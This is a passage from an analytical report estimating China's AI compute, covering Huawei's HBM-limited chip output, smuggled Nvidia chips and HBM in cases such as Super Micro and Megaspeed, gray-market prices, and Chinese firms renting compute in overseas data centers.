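The largest uncertainty is how hard Beijing will push CXMT. If CXMT gave HBM twice as many wafers in 2028 as Wang and colleagues expect, and yields held up, Huawei would reach about 2 percent of Nvidia's compute. To do this, CXMT would have to divert a further fifth of its capacity to HBM during a memory shortage.

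### Smuggled HBM and the 2030 case

HBM can reach China inside other products. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung's memory, supplied Chinese buyers with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. They believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. Wang and colleagues describe other channels that they think are still open. Some Chinese companies buy through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Others import partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips, then remove the HBM and repackage it with Chinese logic dies.

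Nobody has a reliable count of how much HBM is smuggled. Epoch AI estimated the amount by treating all of CoAsia's and Faraday's monthly revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM and dividing it by $15 per gigabyte. It then assumed that 80 percent went to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, which is closer to gray-market prices in China, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. The estimate would stand if middlemen further along the chain took the markup instead. Ordinary sales growth could also account for some of the extra revenue, and the method would miss smuggling through other companies.

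Epoch AI also tested an extreme case, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or about $120 billion at three times that price. For comparison, SK Hynix sold about $52 billion of non-flash memory chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI considers a flow of this size implausible, and it would be very hard to hide. But smuggling only as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would still roughly double Huawei's output in 2028.

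By 2030, Chinese factories could supply much more. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers run 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is still only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028. Some forecasts put the memory makers' total capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month. The calculation is also much rougher than the others, because it depends on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. It assumes that Huawei keeps doubling performance with each generation and that SMIC and the packaging firms can keep up with the memory supply.

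### Other estimates of Huawei's output

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Ascend chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives central estimates of 400,000 for 2025 and 1 million for 2026, along with a high scenario with twice as many chips. Its author, McGuire, is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who opposes loosening the controls.

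Huawei's compute would be a small fraction of Nvidia's whichever estimate is right. In 2026, it would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's in McGuire's central estimate and 4 or 5 percent in the high scenario, and both shares would fall in 2027. But the difference between 1 million and 2 million Ascends matters a great deal to Chinese companies trying to buy chips.

### The other designers

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e in total by roughly the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78 percent of this. The rest of the count looks like this:

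| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller firms | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Together these companies had sold about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but their chips are so much weaker that they supply less than a third as much compute. The figures for some of the smaller firms stop in mid-2025, so the true total is probably a little higher. ChinaTalk based this count largely on company reports, so it is more reliable than its estimates of smuggled or rented compute.

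If Huawei keeps about 80 percent of the domestic total, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese designers together would make around 1.1 million H100e in 2026, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output. The smaller firms cannot easily raise this total by growing, because they need the same HBM as Huawei, and more for them would mostly mean less for Huawei. China Economic Review reported that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar all raised their prices in September, and Popa writes that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

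### What weak software costs

All these totals count peak performance, and Chinese chips deliver less of it in practice, much of which is due to software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia and its customers have improved for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than ten years younger. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to adapt their code and keep it running.

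On paper, the Ascend 910C has 76 percent of an H100's performance, but DeepSeek's researchers measured about 60 percent, according to McGuire. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 output would be about 700,000 H100e instead of 880,000. This estimate is rough because it relies on one company's tests of one chip. Large clusters probably lose more performance. In Huawei's newest system, which connects 8,192 chips, distant chips share links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them down.

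Software can make a big difference to how much the same chip produces. In a test cited by Epoch AI, an Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one model-serving program and 9,228 with another. Better software could therefore let Chinese companies get considerably more out of the Ascend chips they already have, without new factories.

The loss is greatest in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for serving models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. An H100e from a Chinese factory can therefore replace an imported one fairly well for serving models, but much less well for training them.

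The gap between CANN and CUDA may narrow. Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to fix problems in CANN, and Huawei has published much of the code so that they can. The Ascend 950 also has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming, which should make existing programs easier to move over. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still considered CANN years behind CUDA, and Chinese labs still chose Nvidia's chips when they could get them.

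## How many chips are smuggled, and at what price?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand H100 equivalents (H100e) into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the compute then physically in the country, and three-quarters of what Huawei will probably make in 2026. Chinese buyers seem to pay around 1.5 to 2 times the list price for smuggled chips. The volume is so uncertain mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected.

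### From a lawful sale to a resale in China

The known schemes usually start when a server maker sells machines containing Nvidia chips to a company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, that claims it will use them itself. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors said neither destination required a license at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

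The buyer or a broker then sends the servers on to China. Goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies on the way, with doctored export papers and false labels, according to a person familiar with the practice cited in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* (2025). In the Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand name. In the Tampa case, the buyer on paper was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal.

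Resale is legal in China, so the trade there is fairly open. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. By May 2025, distributors were offering Nvidia's B200 to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI companies, according to a Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

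The end users are harder to identify. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, usually through little-known suppliers and as part of much larger contracts. Chinese financing filings appear to show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The servers reportedly belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

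### Super Micro

The largest case to reach a court concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

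The $2.5 billion covers all the servers the company bought, and prosecutors have not said exactly how much of that reached China. They allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025, and that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI converts the full amount to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, so it is hard to believe that most of them ever ran there.

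The scheme continued despite inspections and arrests in other cases. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working copies and that the real machines had already left for China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions. According to Fortune (2026), a broker sent Liaw a government press release in August 2025 about some of the arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and kept working with the others.

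Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters, 2026). The plea agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, cut ties with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* (2026). Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a scheme existed, but no court has established its size.

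### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to customers including Alibaba. Renting to Chinese companies in this way was generally legal. Megaspeed is alleged to have also sent some of its chips to China, which it categorically denies.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. If most of the other 50,000 were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, they would amount to 111,000 H100 equivalents. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington decided in December 2025 to allow their sale.

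Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company counted every one. But Nvidia has not published the number it found in the extra warehouses. It also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia gave US officials too low a figure for the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. That figure was also 50,000 short. If these are the same chips, Nvidia's auditors may have missed them because they were not on the list, rather than because they had gone to China.

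Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed later. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, for about $787 million. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through people and companies that may have ties to China. Nvidia's assurances are also weaker evidence than an outside audit would be, because Megaspeed was one of its biggest customers in the region and because Nvidia's board opened an investigation in November 2026 into Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, and China denies the espionage claims.

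The US government confirmed in the same month that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Commerce Department had begun looking into the company in 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead after federal agents visited it in June 2025. Neither department announced charges. For now, the 50,000 chips are best treated as disputed, and any estimate of smuggling should be calculated with and without them.

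### Smaller cases and a report of 240,000 chips

Most other cases are much smaller. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, another cloud company that worked with Nvidia, of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI estimates that it involved about 10,000 chips. The executive has pleaded not guilty. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the central figure. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. At eight chips per server, that is about 600 chips.

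The owner of a California technology company was arrested in October 2026, and US authorities accuse him of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

The largest figure comes from a press report, not a court case. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is believable. The total would be 240,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, or about 600,000 if they were all B200s. This one network could therefore account for a large part of the smuggling that researchers have estimated. But the claim depends on two unnamed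 sources, and nobody has published documents that confirm it.

### A gap in the customs records

Researchers can look for undetected smuggling in trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia would produce such a gap, because exporters have to hide restricted chips from Malaysian customs, but importers have much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

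Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro imply a manufacturer's price of about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of similar AI servers. If the Chinese importers declared gray-market prices twice as high, it would represent only about 90,000. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and two countries' trade figures rarely match even when nobody is cheating.

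Malaysian customs has found some of these shipments. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers declared as computer components, worth about 16.7 million Singapore dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October seizure of servers declared as electric components. Together, the two seizures are worth less than 1 percent of the trade gap for the two preceding years. In December, a Malaysian minister admitted that the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

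SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a much larger mismatch for Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this mismatch arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The mismatch shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but ordinary servers can lawfully take such routes.

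Server prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many contained AI chips and that the trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. Licensed H200s probably explain little of this, since the 40,000 in Grunewald's estimate would come to $1.2 billion at an assumed $30,000 per chip.

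### Estimating smuggling from diverted chips

None of these figures is a total. To get one, Epoch AI modeled diversion and resale separately.

The diversion model starts from a list of publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI first reduces this total, because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that it thinks has become public:

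smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

A simplified version shows how much each part matters. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, so three-quarters is a reasonable midpoint. It allows Megaspeed's contribution to be as low as zero, so the example counts half of the missing chips:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000 H100e
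- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000 H100e
- All other cases: 30,000 H100e

These add up to 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 percent accurate, which brings the total down to roughly 153,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

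Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost all of that range. The dispute over Megaspeed affects the total much less. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the simplified total is about 440,000 without Megaspeed and 790,000 with all of its missing chips.

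Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. Epoch chose these comparisons over drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave financial records, and catching one can expose years of earlier deals. Its range starts at 10 percent, but it gives the upper end as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

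There is a good argument that more than a quarter of smuggling has become public. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90 percent of the compute allegedly smuggled. If only a quarter of smuggling were public, there would have to be several more schemes of that size that nobody had noticed, or an enormous number of small ones. Schemes worth billions of dollars should be easier to discover than a suitcase of chips, because they involve many people and the chips have to come from a handful of manufacturers.

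But several things point to a low rate. The alleged dummy servers suggest that even a direct inspection can fail, and Malaysia does not know who its chip buyers are. Epoch AI's list, published in April 2026, also does not include the California and Taiwan cases or the report of 240,000 chips. Some of those shipments may date from 2026, but if the report is correct and mostly concerns earlier years, a very large scheme had gone unnoticed. A rate of 25 percent is a defensible guess, but anything from 15 to 50 percent is about as defensible.

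### Estimating it from sales in China

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this approach from Grunewald and Fist, who made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, based on the newspaper counts, and annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and that companies import the rest without going through the gray market, which raises the total to about 146,000.

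The estimate's main weakness is its range for sales per vendor. The 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year if all were at the bottom of that range and 900,000 if all were at the top. The reporters spoke to only a few dozen sellers, who had reasons to exaggerate their business to customers or to understate it. Distributors may also buy from one another, so the method may count some chips twice. Fewer journalists counted vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors that year to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for some much larger sellers while the H20 was banned, one of which reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips then.

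Through 2025, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two models, with more weight on the diversion model, to reach its estimate of 660,000. This is closer to the resale figure even though diversion has more weight, because both models include a small chance of very high totals, and averaging random draws from two such distributions pushes the median up.

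Averaging also narrows the range, probably by too much. The lower end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either model. This would make sense if the models' errors were independent and tended to cancel out, but the models share some evidence. Super Micro servers were popular on the Chinese gray market, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell how many of the chips the Financial Times saw were also in the Super Micro indictment. A total of 200,000 H100e is therefore more plausible than the published range suggests.

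### Other estimates

The other estimates are in the same region, with one that covers a later period:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Not given | Roughly 1.1 to 1.6 million, converted from "more than 1.5GW" |

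The first three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and extended the CNAS method to 2025, and Epoch AI's resale model borrows heavily from CNAS. These models are also sensitive to single cases. News of the Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Much of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the types of chip they assume. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so Epoch AI estimates 47 percent more compute from 23 percent more chips. The evidence favors Epoch AI's assumption, because the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available chip on the Chinese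 gray market in 2025.

SemiAnalysis gives its estimate in units of power. Nanos and colleagues state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Converting this to H100e takes some assumptions. The H100 draws about 700 watts per H100e, and the B200 about 475. If servers, networking and cooling double these figures, and the 1.5 gigawatts includes all of that equipment:

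- if all the chips are H100s: 1.5 GW ÷ 1,400 W ≈ 1.1 million H100e
- if all the chips are B200s: 1.5 GW ÷ 950 W ≈ 1.6 million H100e

If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips themselves, both results double. A mix of chips would total around 1.3 million, twice Epoch AI's median.

The two estimates may be compatible, because the SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026 and Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. At $17,700 per H100e, the $11 billion of trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026 would buy about 620,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.28 million, close to SemiAnalysis's 1.3 million. This is only modest evidence that both are roughly right, because the $11 billion may include ordinary servers and gray-market markups, and SemiAnalysis bases its total partly on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

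Smuggling is fairly small compared with Nvidia's business but very large for China, which had far fewer chips to begin with. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about 6 percent of the 4.5 million that Nvidia sold that year. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Grunewald, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Economist that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024.

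### Gray-market prices

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Three large deals in its list of cases give a resale value:

| Deal | Manufacturer's price per chip | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips, $103 million | $25,000 | $51,500 |
| 2,400 chips, $120 million | Not given | $50,000 |
| 4,800 chips, $230 million | $37,500 | $48,000 |

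The resale prices are all close to $50,000, while the markup ranges from 1.3 to 2.1. The markups vary mainly because the manufacturer's prices do, and some of those prices may include more of the server than others. The chips in all three deals perform about as well as an H100, so the price per H100e was also about $50,000.

Smuggled compute seems to have become cheaper when the B200 arrived. The manufacturer's price for the Super Micro servers was about $17,700 per H100e, and a markup of 1.5 to 2 times would raise that to between $27,000 and $35,000. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found in 2025 to about 44,000 H100e, or $23,000 each. Both calculations assume a mix of chips, so they are less reliable than the prices in the table, but buyers could probably get an H100e for well under $50,000 by mid-2025.

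A markup of this size is modest for a trade that can bring long prison sentences, especially since it also has to cover middlemen, repackaging and shipments seized by customs. If smugglers had struggled to find chips or lost many in transit, competition among Chinese buyers should have pushed prices much higher. The prices up to 2025 therefore suggest that enforcement had made banned chips more expensive but not scarce.

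### What the buyer gives up

Besides paying more, the buyer goes without Nvidia's repairs, which matters most in large clusters. ChinaTalk doubts that much of the smuggled compute is usable in such clusters, but notes that nobody knows how well other engineers can fix Nvidia's hardware. Chinese companies have had several years to learn, and a country with this many smuggled chips can support independent repair shops. The lack of service probably lowers the value of a smuggled chip by much less than half, since buyers pay well above list price.

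Buyers also struggle to get enough identical chips at once. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers interviewed by the Wall Street Journal had only dozens. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one server. A company that wanted 30,000 H100s for a training cluster would need 120 orders of 250 chips, and might end up with different chip models and network equipment, delivered at different times. Small lots are better for serving AI models, because each server can answer requests largely on its own.

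Large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. But some smugglers still moved chips in bulk. If the Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China within a few weeks in 2025 had the same mix of chips as the whole $2.5 billion worth, they held about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. A single buyer could have built a substantial training cluster with them, but prosecutors have not said how many buyers there were.

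The legal risk falls mostly on people outside China. Each defendant in the Super Micro case faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate export controls and up to five years on each of two other counts. The main risk to the buyer in China is that the servers never arrive. In the Taiwanese case, 56 of the 130 servers allegedly did not reach China. A company can tolerate such losses if it is adding to a large stock of chips, but it cannot easily plan a training run around servers that may not arrive.

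## How much compute do Chinese firms rent abroad?

By spring 2026, Chinese firms were probably renting between 670,000 and 1 million H100e abroad, about as much compute as Huawei will make in all of 2026. Many of the rented chips are Nvidia's newer models. Large customers seem to pay roughly $6,000 to $14,000 a year for each H100e. Almost all of these figures come from press reports and educated guesses, because the cloud companies do not disclose their customers.

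### Two ways to rent, and why they were legal

Chinese firms can rent chips abroad in two ways. The simpler is to open an account with a cloud company and pay for chips by the hour, or reserve them for a few months. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100s and H100s this way through Amazon Web Services, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The other is a dedicated data center, where a non-Chinese company buys and installs chips for one Chinese customer that commits to renting them for years. The customer gets thousands of identical chips on one fast network, which a large training run requires.

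The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the resulting compute for five to seven years.

Grunewald explains that both forms were generally lawful until November 2026, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor the owner's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, could therefore rent thousands of Nvidia chips from a British company without the license it would have needed to buy even one chip.

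US officials knew about this gap. In *AI*, a newsletter post summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, Parekh (2026) argues that two administrations chose to leave it open. The Biden administration had written a broader licensing rule for chip exports, but the Trump administration revoked it in May 2025 and took 18 months to replace it.

The ownership test is harder to apply when the customer finances the owner. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, one of its suppliers of rented chips, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald comments that the arrangement looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that, instead of renting, a Chinese company may lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

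### The known projects

ByteDance seems to be the largest renter. Its main known project is a cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute and had to use a range for its size. ByteDance is also the anchor customer of Aolani Cloud, which has about $2.5 billion of hardware in Malaysia. It reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the data center operator DayOne's business as well.

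Tencent has signed several large deals. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, October 2026) describes a five-year contract for Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips the contract covers.

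Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent will use 6,000 of Nscale's chips in Indonesia, and ByteDance's subsidiary Spring rents more than 2,000 in Norway.

The table converts these deals to H100e. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e and prices Aolani's hardware at $17,700 per H100e, the figure for the Super Micro servers in the previous section.

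| Customer and provider | Location | What was reported | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | $2.5 billion of hardware | Up to 140,000 |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 5,000 |
| Tencent, a Japanese provider | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | 100,000 chips of unknown type | 100,000 to 250,000 |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |

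These deals total 300,000 to 450,000 H100e. The total would be lower if Aolani's $2.5 billion includes a lot of networking equipment, or if Oracle is supplying chips weaker than the H100. Some of the chips may not be running yet, since news reports usually give the full size of a contract rather than what the provider has installed.

The table leaves out Alibaba, for which there are no good chip counts, and the Johor cluster with Oracle, which may be larger than anything in the table. Alibaba and ByteDance have both trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Alibaba also plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia, backed by the investment firm BlackRock. ChinaTalk found a confirmed number of chips in only a few cases, including that of INF Tech, a much smaller Chinese AI developer.

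### Two estimates of the total

ChinaTalk built its April 2026 estimate from individual projects. It gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, starting with ByteDance's in Johor and Tencent's and Alibaba's elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered deals. Drawing random values from all these ranges gave a median of 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. By ChinaTalk's count, renting was the largest of China's four routes to AI compute.

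The range is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access the most uncertain part of its work, yet the top of this range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. The multiplier for undiscovered deals, like the detection rate in the smuggling models, accounts for activity that nobody has detected, and there is just as little evidence for its value.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, worked from both ends. The upper bound starts with all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied from 2022 to 2025 and removes those that Chinese firms could not have rented:

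1. The four companies' chips come to about 20 million H100e.
2. Removing sales to China, and to companies without a cloud business, leaves 16 million.
3. Removing the compute that cloud companies have set aside for American frontier labs leaves 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's many smaller customers brings the total to about 9 million.

Chinese firms could reach 9 million H100e only by renting every available chip in the world, so that figure is a poor estimate of what they actually use. King's lower bound is more informative because it counts what journalists have reported Chinese firms renting. It comes to 670,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the rentable total, and King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median would be 11 percent of the rentable total.

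A count of reported deals could be too low, because it misses deals that reporters haven't found, or too high, because it may include chips that are still on order. A larger share of renting than of smuggling has probably become public, since renting was legal and customers had less to hide. But most of the reported deals are huge, and hundreds of small accounts could easily go unnoticed.

King writes that ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100e rented abroad would raise China's compute by at least 80 percent. The increase is only 56 percent on ChinaTalk's own figures, which put compute inside China at about 1.8 million H100e.

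ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different writer, who worked out how much compute China's AI industry would need to train and serve its models. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e for the whole country. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves 1 million for rented chips. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork and small errors in the total have a large effect on the remainder. If true demand were 20 percent lower or higher, the remainder would be about 400,000 or 1.5 million.

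### Signs of growth in 2026

IFP's October 2026 estimate of current use is similar, but IFP forecast a steep rise. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), IFP estimated that remote access provided 1 million of 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and would provide 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, raising the rented share from 22 to 32 percent. IFP published this forecast before the United States began requiring licenses for the data centers involved.

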